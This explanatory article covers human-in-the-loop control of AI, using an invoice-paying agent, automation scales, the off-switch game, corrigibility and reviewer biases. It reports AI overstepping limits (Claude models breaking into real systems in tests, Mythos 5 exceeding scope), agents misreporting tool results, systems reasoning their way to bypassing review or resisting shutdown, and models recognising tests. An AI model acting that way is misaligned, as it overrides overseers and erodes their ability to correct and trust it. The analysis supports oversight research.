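# Human-in-the-loop control of advanced AI and human command authority

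## Where a human can stand in a decision made by an AI system

Under human-in-the-loop control, an automated system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. For example, a bank officer might have to sign off a transfer that software has prepared. The idea is older than modern artificial intelligence (AI), but it has become a common answer to AI's risks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act treats effective human oversight as a primary safeguard, and that developers and the companies that buy from them have converged on the same practice.

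Human-in-the-loop control rests on the view that people should keep the final say over consequential decisions as AI systems grow more capable, and should not give it up merely because a machine is quicker or cheaper. Command authority is the recognised right of a named person to order, refuse or stop an action, and the duty to answer for it. Whether a person can exercise that right depends a good deal on where they stand in relation to the machine's decision. The phrase "human in the loop" is less precise about that position than it sounds.

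### Sensing, deciding, acting

One example is an AI system that pays a company's invoices. It opens the incoming mail and reads a €4,800 invoice from an office chair supplier (sensing). It compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and chooses whether to pay, hold or query it (deciding). Then it sends a payment order to the bank (acting). The payment changes the company's balance and records, which the system reads before it turns to the next invoice, so the three steps form a loop.

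Human factors researchers often divide the loop into more stages. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, describes four that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The extra stages matter for oversight because errors can enter early. If the system misreads a digit in the supplier's account number, the payment order will look correct to a person who sees only the finished version.

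With a human **in the loop**, the system prepares the payment and waits. The company's accountant sees the supplier's name, the amount, the bank account and the matching purchase order, and can approve, refuse or correct the payment. A Friday due date and forty other invoices in the queue may put pressure on the accountant, but the system sets no time limit and sends no money until the accountant approves.

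With a human **on the loop**, the system makes payments by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The accountant has a list of scheduled payments with a stop button beside each, and perhaps a switch that halts everything. If the accountant is at lunch and stops nothing, the payments still go out. The designers decide how long the system waits between scheduling a payment and sending it. If the batch goes to the bank at 4 p.m., the accountant has seven hours to stop a payment scheduled at 9 a.m., but only two minutes to stop one scheduled at 3.58 p.m.

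With a human **out of the loop**, the system pays the invoice, and no one can step in before the payment goes through. The accountant finds the payment in the ledger the next morning. They can then ask the supplier for the money back, report a fraud to the bank or change the rules for future invoices.

The human's position can be set separately for each action, so one system can combine several positions. The same invoice software might file documents unsupervised, pay small regular bills under supervision, and wait for a signature before paying an account for the first time. The human's position does not determine how bad a mistake will be. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the design of the workflow, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. A transfer to a swindler is equally hard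 to recover whether or not a person approved it, while a misfiled invoice takes a moment to refile, whoever made the error.

The on-the-loop position is the least stable of the three because it depends so much on how long the person has to intervene. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked for decades on human control of automation, described what intervening involves in *Automation as alien* (2014). When an alert comes, air traffic controllers who leave routine monitoring to software must drop an unrelated task, look at the situation and understand it, decide what to do, and get a message to the aircraft. An accountant has to do much the same with a doubtful payment.

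Weapons are the extreme case. The C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its operator has half a second to override it, according to the military analyst Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch cites in *Losing Humanity* (2012). Human Rights Watch counts some weapons that nominally have a person on the loop as out-of-the-loop weapons in effect, because the supervision is so limited.

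### Three traditions behind one phrase

Mitchell and colleagues trace the term "human in the loop" to three separate lineages, in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and "the loop" means something different in each.

In aviation and industrial control, the loop is the control loop of a machine, and the person in it flies the aircraft or runs the plant. Automation turned that person into a supervisor. In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. When engineers in these fields worry that a pilot has dropped out of the loop, they mean the pilot has lost track of what the aircraft is doing.

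In the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco, for example, the pilots had full power to intervene but did not know until too late that they needed to. During the approach, the automatic throttle changed to a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. According to the accident report that Sheridan quotes, neither the two pilots nor the observer in the cockpit noticed.

In the debate over weapons, the loop concerns permission to use force. Human Rights Watch calls a weapon "human-in-the-loop" if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the US Department of Defense's categories to the loop terms: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, human-supervised ones a human on it, and lethal autonomous ones a human out of it. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because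 an operator chose the target, even though the missile then uses autonomous functions to reach it, with no human in the control loop during flight.

Even within this tradition, people use the labels differently. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the Department's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons under human supervision, so two people can say "autonomous" and mean different weapons.

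In machine learning, the loop is the process by which people improve a model. They label examples, the model learns from the labels, and the developers send them more examples to label, often the ones where the model's predictions were least certain. A clerk who marks ten thousand old invoices as genuine or fraudulent is a human in the loop in this sense, even if the clerk never sees a payment before it leaves the company.

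The three jobs are easy to confuse because one person may now do all of them with one click. An accountant who rejects an AI system's proposed payment prevents a loss, withholds authorisation and perhaps supplies a training example. But the jobs give very different assurances. A company that promises its customers "a human in the loop" could truthfully mean an alert supervisor, an officer with the power to refuse, or a labeller whose work ended last year.

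Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, adopt a distinction from earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues. Many systems called "human in the loop" are better described as "AI in the loop", because a person makes the decision and the software advises. Cheng and Cheng reserve "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the process and calls on people selectively. In this sense, the human in the loop has less authority than most outsiders would suppose.

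The sense of "human in the loop" that matters most for command comes from weapons, where the system acts only after a person approves. A necessary warning from aviation is that a person can have the power to approve an action and still not know what is going on. That worry also lies behind "meaningful human control", a stricter standard that requires enough human involvement for the outcome to reflect human reasons and for a person to answer for it.

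### Ten levels of automation

"In the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" form a coarse scale. Sheridan and Verplank introduced a finer one in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that people then tended to think a system was either automated or not, and the two engineers wanted to show the steps between. The table condenses the version of the scale that Shneiderman reproduces and adds the invoice example in the last column.

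| Level | What the computer does | If the accountant does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No payment |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | No payment |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | No payment |
| 4 | Suggests one | No payment |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No payment |
| **6** | **Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts** | **The payment goes out: silence now counts as consent** |
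| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The payment has already gone |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The payment has already gone |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The payment has already gone |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The payment has already gone |

At both level 5 and level 6, the computer picks one action and can carry it out, and a person can prevent it. If the person doesn't respond because they are busy, asleep or overwhelmed, the payment is blocked at level 5 but goes through at level 6. Sheridan's nine-step version of 2014 drops one of the upper levels but keeps the veto at step six.

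The accountant is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. At levels 7 to 10 the accountant is out of the loop, at least for a payment that completes at once. If the job is slower, such as moving a year's records to a new database, the notice at level 7 might come early enough for someone to stop the rest of it.

The scale doesn't specify how long the "limited time" at level 6 is, so a seven-hour veto period and the C-RAM operator's half second both count as level 6. It also gives a whole system one number, even though the invoice software may read and match documents entirely by itself and still need a signature to pay. The four stages proposed in 2000 were partly a fix for this second problem, because they let designers discuss the degree of automation at each stage.

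Shneiderman objects, more fundamentally, that a single scale from human control to full automation makes every increase in automation look like a loss of human control. Modern cameras and lifts are highly automated, yet their users still feel in charge. Invoice software that reads every document, flags a changed bank account and lets the accountant set spending limits would likewise be more automated than a paper tray and easier to control. Shneiderman does accept that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, must act too fast for anyone to step in.

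Sheridan seems to have had doubts about the scale too. Shneiderman quotes a remark from 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected", and the later book adds that the descriptions in the 1978 report were never meant as design guidance. The scale still works well, though, for finding the point at which a person's silence changes its meaning.

### AI agents and permission prompts

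Software has paid invoices for years without raising many of these questions, because it followed fixed rules. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) distinguishes between business tasks performed by a human, a rule-based bot and an AI agent. A bot pays when the total on the invoice equals the total on the purchase order, and otherwise stops. An AI agent, an AI system that acts through tools, can read the supplier's email about a late delivery surcharge, look up the contract, conclude that the surcharge is valid and pay the higher sum. It does this without a rule for that case that someone wrote and approved in advance.

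Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text and cannot move money by itself. The software around the model gives it a list of tools, such as ones for searching the mailbox, looking up purchase orders and sending payments. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and fills in details such as the payee, account and amount. The software runs the call and returns the result, and the model then writes its next step. The sense-decide-act loop therefore repeats many times while the agent processes a single invoice.

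With a permission prompt, the agent interrupts that loop to request a person's approval of one action. This puts a human in the loop for that action alone. In Cheng and Cheng's design, the agent sends a request containing the task's state, the proposed action, a confidence level and any limits that apply. A separate component identifies who has the right role to answer, which for a payment may be a manager in a particular reporting line, and delivers the request by message, email or dashboard. The agent receives the answer and resumes accordingly.

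The usefulness of an approval prompt depends largely on what triggers it. If the payment tool cannot run without a recorded approval, the agent cannot pay before asking. If the developers have only instructed the model to ask about unusual invoices, the model must first recognise an invoice as unusual, and a well-made forgery looks like any other invoice. What the prompt shows also matters. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the known faults of agents include calling real tools with wrong details and misreporting what tools have returned, so an approver who reads only the agent's summary may approve something other than what will happen.

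Researchers have since drawn up scales for agents as well. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes them as successors to the 1978 levels and the car industry's levels of driving automation. It adopts the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), which grades an agent by the role left to its user. An operator directs everything the agent does, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, and a consultant is asked for expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

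The approver's place in relation to the loop varies by payment. The accountant is in the loop when the agent wants to pay an unfamiliar account, but on the loop or out of it for the monthly chair order. Someone has to decide in advance how much oversight each kind of payment gets, and that choice may affect the outcome more than any single approval.

By August 2026, agents were carrying out many steps in a row without direct human involvement. Mitchell and colleagues report that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. The person expected to review this work is usually the user, who started the agent to complete a task such as paying invoices.

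## The argument for leaving final decisions with humans

A company that makes its accountant approve every payment to a new supplier pays for that rule in time and wages. The usual justification is a safety argument with four premises:

1. Nobody can yet verify an AI system's aims and competence well enough before putting it to use.
2. Some errors are irreversible.
3. An informed person who can refuse an action lowers the expected loss.
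4. Authority is hard to recover once people have given it away.

The conclusion is that people should keep the final say wherever an error would be serious and permanent, even if the system would decide faster. Premises 1 and 2 describe a danger, and premise 3 explains why a human veto would help protect against it. Premise 4 rules out the alternative of letting the system decide now and taking the power back if things go badly.

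### Verifying a system before use

Developers can read the rules of a rule-based bot, but an AI agent's behaviour results from training on vast amounts of data, and no one can simply read its aims from the trained system. Developers instead test the agent and infer how it will behave elsewhere.

Several tests that went wrong in 2026 show how shaky the inference can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, staff found a set of transcripts that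 the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved similarly in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's usual cyber safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. The incident still shows that a capable model can overstep when its testers do not expect it to.

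A sceptic can accept all this and still reject premise 1. Nobody verifies a surgeon's or a pilot's aims perfectly either. The remaining risk only has to be low enough, and outside reviewers have recently agreed that it is.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published the most relevant review on 20 October 2026. It examined the claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where models have aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as their best guess. They did so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out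 misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

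On balance, the agreement supports premise 1. A system that is safe because it is weak gives no assurance that a stronger successor will be safe. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its case, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

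METR later had far more access for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

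Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but a good score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test.

The comparison with surgeons and pilots also has a weakness. Copies of one AI model share its faults and can act on them in thousands of places at once, while a hospital's surgeons have different faults and each work on one patient at a time.

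### Errors that nobody can undo

A misfiled invoice is easy to correct, but money sent to a swindler is usually gone for good, as is the secrecy of a customer list that an agent has posted online. Irreversibility makes the loss larger and removes a second safeguard, which is noticing the mistake afterwards and repairing it.

In its risk report, Anthropic makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from its internal use of its models. It also distinguishes monitoring after an action from measures that block the action. Monitoring afterward may be enough for a misfiled document, but only a measure that works beforehand, such as a human veto, can prevent the loss from an irreversible act.

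Refusing or delaying an action can also do irreversible harm. An accountant who holds a payment may lose the supplier, and a doctor who waits for a colleague's approval may lose the patient. A human veto therefore makes sense only where waiting does less harm than the errors it might prevent.

But when waiting does little harm, wrongly delaying an action is often easier to correct than wrongly taking it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this asymmetry in a 1974 paper on whether to develop wild land. If one choice is permanent and better information is coming, keeping the other choice open has a value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. A company that holds an invoice today can still pay it tomorrow, but it may be unable to recover a payment it makes today.

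### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives premise 3 a mathematical form. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it has only probabilities for the possible values of U. It can act without waiting for the human, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

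Suppose first that the human judges perfectly. If the robot decides without waiting for the human, its best policy is to act when the action's average value, E[U], is positive and otherwise do nothing. That policy is worth max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when its actual value, U, is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the outcome is worth max(U, 0). Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] on average.

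In every single case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as the average of either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The two sides are equal only when the action is certain not to be harmful or certain not to be useful, so the human has nothing to correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the standard theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

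If an action gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2, acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Deferring to a perfect judge, who blocks the action whenever it would lose, has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The difference of 6 is the expected loss that the judge prevents.

The perfect judge adds much less when bad outcomes are reversible. If someone could always spot the bad outcome later and repair it for 3, acting at once would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, and the perfect judge would add only 0.6. Premise 3 therefore justifies much expense only if premise 2 also holds.

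Human reviewers make mistakes, and their time costs money. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is bad, L the loss if a bad action goes ahead, and G the gain if a good one does. The reviewer stops a share r of bad actions (the catch rate) and blocks a share f of good ones (the wrongful refusal rate). Each review costs c.

Without review, the action is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. With review, only a share 1 − f of the good actions and 1 − r of the bad ones get through, so it is worth (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − r)L − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves the losses the reviewer prevents, minus the gains the reviewer blocks, minus the cost of the review. Review therefore pays when:

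pLr − (1 − p)Gf > c

The table applies the left-hand side to the same gamble, with five invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Catch rate r | Wrongful refusal rate f | Value of review before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Hurried | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses half of everything at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Catch rate alone is a poor measure of whether a reviewer is useful. The hurried reviewer stops a fifth of the harmful actions but provides no net benefit, because blocking good actions cancels out the gain. The random reviewer has the same catch rate as the careful one but does more harm than good.

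For the invoice agent, suppose that 1 invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, that the accountant catches 60 per cent of the frauds and wrongly holds 1 per cent of the genuine invoices, and that paying a genuine invoice on time is worth €20 to the company. On a €4,800 invoice, review prevents an expected loss of €2.88 but loses about €0.20 by delaying genuine payments. Review is therefore worthwhile if the check costs less than €2.68, or about four minutes of an accountant's time at €40 an hour. On a €100 invoice, review prevents only €0.06 of expected loss, so even a free check would do more harm than good. If each check costs €2, the company should review invoices above roughly €3,700 and pay smaller ones without review.

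So premise 3 holds for some reviewers and decisions but not others, depending largely on what "informed" means. If the accountant sees only the agent's summary, r falls towards zero for forged invoices, however conscientious the accountant is. How high r and f are in practice has to be measured.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a fairly favourable model of human error. Their imperfect human lets an action through with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. Mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With β set to 5 in the example above, the human would wrongly refuse about 12 per cent of the good actions but let through only about 1 in 400 of the bad ones, and deferring would still be worth about 7. A forger, however, works hard to make a seriously harmful action look routine, so the reviewer could easily be least reliable where the stakes are highest.

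### Taking authority back

Premise 4 is the reason for caution about using the break-even rule to remove the reviewer whenever the numbers look good and bring them back if the numbers get worse.

Yet people delegate all the time and remain in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the best version of this objection. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A finance director who no longer approves individual invoices may still set the budget and choose the software, and may get more of what they want than before. On this view, people can control what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems involved.

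The same account also covers what people need to take authority back. According to Chin and colleagues, staying in control requires the ability to change one's goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to handle disturbances, and subordinate systems whose goals fit the overall ones. Any of these can decay while results are still good. The director may keep the right to take invoices away from the agent long after the last employee who knew the suppliers has left. The director then has formal authority (the right to decide under the rules) but little real authority (actual influence over what happens).

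Chin and colleagues summarise a 2025 argument by Kulveit and others that whole societies could drift this way, as economies, cultures and states each come to depend less on people and so respond less to what people want. No single handover in this account looks like a mistake. Competitive pressure makes each one harder to reverse, because an organisation that returns to purely human decisions bears the disadvantage while its competitors do not.

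The difficulty of recovery therefore varies widely. A firm that keeps trained staff and runs a manual process twice a year can probably go back to processing its own invoices in a week. Premise 4 is strongest where nobody has kept the staff and practice needed to take over, or where the system might resist.

### Why a confident system would not defer

A system can resist being switched off without anything like a survival instinct, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee, for example, cannot do so once someone has switched it off. "The Off-Switch Game" describes one case in which a system would still leave the switch alone, which is when it is unsure what the human wants and treats the human's decision as evidence about it.

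A system could apply the same break-even rule using its own estimate, p, of the chance that its action is bad. With the careful reviewer from the table and a review that costs nothing, waiting beats acting only if 15p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must exceed 1 in 16. The true chance of harm in the example is 1 in 5, but an overconfident system that puts it at 1 in 20 would calculate that asking the human makes things worse.

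If the system is certain that the action is good, p is 0 and the value of review is −Gf. This value is zero if the human never refuses wrongly, so the system gains nothing by deferring. If the human sometimes refuses wrongly, the value is negative and the system has a reason to bypass review. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when a robot is sure of the human's preferences, deferring to the human is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

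It is sometimes right for a system not to let its user switch it off. For example, if a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone, putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and others that makes the same point about adults: when people are not perfectly rational, a system that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders.

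Designers might try to solve the problem by making systems less certain, but this can also make them less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding uncertainty beyond that made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The game also leaves out several things that matter. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the original paper's caveat that a system able to learn what the human wants from another source may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a finding by Garber and others that even a system with the right aims may resist shutdown when it knows things the human does not. The largest gap, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, is that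 the result holds only for a system already trying to serve the human. How to build such a system is an open problem, and Premise 1 is the worry that a system might not be trying to serve the human.

Researchers therefore also look for **corrigibility**, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its legitimate overseers, whatever else it aims at. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) traces the idea to Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 asked for agents that tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off. They also wanted these agents to avoid deceiving the programmers, preserve safety measures, and tend to repair broken ones. The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on the narrower problem of creating an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, and that doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press.

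The agent is banned from causing its own shutdown because one early approach made the agent indifferent to shutdown, and a small miscalculation could then give it a reason to cause one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban, since people might well want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives a method for modifying any goal so that a system with that goal accepts updates. Nobody has yet shown that training reliably gives a large model this disposition, so premise 4 still has some force, because people can count on taking authority back from a system only if they know it will let them.

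### Accountability and legitimacy

Some reasons for human authority would apply even if AI systems were safe. One is that somebody should answer for a serious decision. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could have predicted and controlled what it did. When a machine learns from experience, neither may be able to, and blaming them seems unfair. Robert Sparrow applied this idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that a war crime could not properly be blamed on the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

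The law can close part of the gap by making a company pay for harm its systems cause, whether or not the company was at fault. But people want more from accountability than compensation. If a system wrongly stops a family's benefits, the family may also want someone to explain the decision, admit it was wrong and have the power to change it.

Putting a human in the loop does not guarantee any of that. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. In her cases, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. An accountant who must approve 400 payments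 an hour is in the same position. Accountability is a reason to give people real authority, and it counts against requiring their signature only so that there is someone to blame.

A separate argument concerns the legitimacy of power over other people. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that who should rule matters less than how people can remove bad rulers without violence. By that standard, a wise ruler whom nobody can remove is still a danger. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher raised a related concern that algorithms may improve decisions while making them too opaque for citizens to understand or contest.

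Many officials are also opaque and hard to remove, and an agency can replace software more easily than a judge. But someone must be able to order the replacement and answer to the public for it, so this objection moves human authority up a level without removing it. The argument applies to courts, benefits offices and police forces, but hardly at all to a company buying office chairs. There is also no fixed way to weigh accountability and legitimacy against other benefits. If a system made 10 per cent fewer wrongful benefit decisions than officials do, people who value both safety and answerability could reasonably disagree about whether to use it.

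### When the system does better alone

Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, argues that human control often provides only the appearance of safety. Davidovic first points out that some weapons must react faster than people can, and that some coordinate hundreds of drones in ways no operator can follow. If such a system works better without a human in the loop, safety cannot be the reason to keep one there.

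Under the break-even rule, human review is not worthwhile in these cases, and defenders of the safety argument have to concede them. They can still ask for good evidence that the system does better than human reviewers, including in the rare cases where the loss is greatest. If a catastrophic error occurs once in 100,000 decisions, a trial of 10,000 decisions has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The system would then look better than its human reviewers even though the trial had not tested it on those rare cases. Where errors are frequent and quickly noticed, a trial can settle whether the system does better, and Davidovic's conclusion follows.

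The second point is harder to answer. Developers test these systems with their operators, and when the results are poor, they often change the display or the training until operators give the right answer. Davidovic imagines testers who wrongly distrust a targeting system whenever a legitimate target stands next to something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the testers then correctly agree with the system. This improves accuracy, but the operator's agreement is no longer an independent check. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is valuable because it carries information the robot lacks. An operator who sees only what leads to agreement adds very little and cannot fairly take responsibility for the result.

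Davidovic wants to keep human judgement but allows that it can enter before the last step. The Aegis naval defence system can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, so its commander chooses in advance among "doctrines" that set how much it may do by itself against each kind of threat. Davidovic doubts that approving one target differs much morally from defining a class of targets on equally good information. If that is right, humans can keep the final say without approving the last step, provided that whoever sets the rules understands what those rules permit. Sometimes the better choice is not to use the system at all, as Davidovic suggests for killer robots that use facial recognition.

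### Obedience to a bad commander

The discussion so far has been about a well-meaning but fallible person having the final say. But a director who wants to steal from the company has needed an accountant's cooperation, and the accountant might refuse, stall or call the police, whereas an obedient invoice agent would make the payment. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a similar point about political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argued that people who seize power have depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that loyal AI systems could make that cooperation unnecessary.

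Corrigibility does not prevent harm from bad direction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent. A system can accept every correction and still do harm, or do good while refusing to let anyone stop it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. It also describes designing agents that accept legitimate authority but refuse misuse as an unsolved problem.

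The off-switch game suggests a partial answer, because the human in it has only a veto. At worst, a malicious person with a veto can block every good action and let the bad ones through, which lowers the expected value by 8 in the example. A malicious person who can order any action could cause unlimited losses. The safety argument therefore supports a right to stop an AI system much more strongly than a right to make it do things. A system could accept shutdown from its overseers but refuse to carry out a crime for them. A malicious person can still do damage with a veto, as when a director who is stealing switches off the software that detects fraud.

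*Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats the question of who has legitimate authority over an AI agent as partly a matter of governance, since developers, companies and users may all have claims on the same agent. Organisations faced this problem long before AI and often handled it by dividing authority. For example, a director may order a payment, but the accountant may refuse it, and the bank will not send it without both signatures. An AI agent can follow the same rule, as long as the director cannot change the agent's settings alone.

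## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

An accountant who can refuse payments protects the company only from the bad ones they recognise. Premise 3 of the safety argument is that an informed person with a veto lowers the expected loss. Whether this is true therefore depends on how many bad actions the reviewer stops and how many good ones they block.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, gives reasons to expect that people will struggle to catch an automated system's errors. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. If the computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, Bainbridge asked, how can the human tell which decisions to accept? Better automation makes the problem worse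 in one respect, because failures become rarer and the person gets less practice before having to deal with one.

### Watching, agreeing and anchoring

A reviewer's attention is the first thing to fail. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step around a clock face and report when it occasionally jumped two steps. They began to miss more of the jumps within half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display on which little happens for much longer than that. Making operators keep a log is a poor remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

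Rare errors are also harder to spot than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. Their volunteers missed 7 per cent of the target objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An accountant looking for one forged invoice in a thousand has an even harder job, so the 60 per cent catch rate in the earlier invoice example may be too high. People who answer an AI agent's permission prompts can suffer from **approval fatigue**, a decline in attention from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

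An alert reviewer can still fail through **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

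Expertise helped, but not nearly enough. The drop would probably be a different size in ordinary clinics, where AI systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and a wrong rating could harm a patient.

An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result casts doubt on the expectation that a reviewer will find what the software overlooks.

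Knowing about the problem may not prevent it. Sánchez reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received clean advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect. The weakness also extends to advice from people. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

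Anchoring is a related effect in which a person's answer shifts towards the first one they see. It does not require trust in the source. In a demonstration that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what share of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw a high number gave higher estimates, even though the number had nothing to do with the question.

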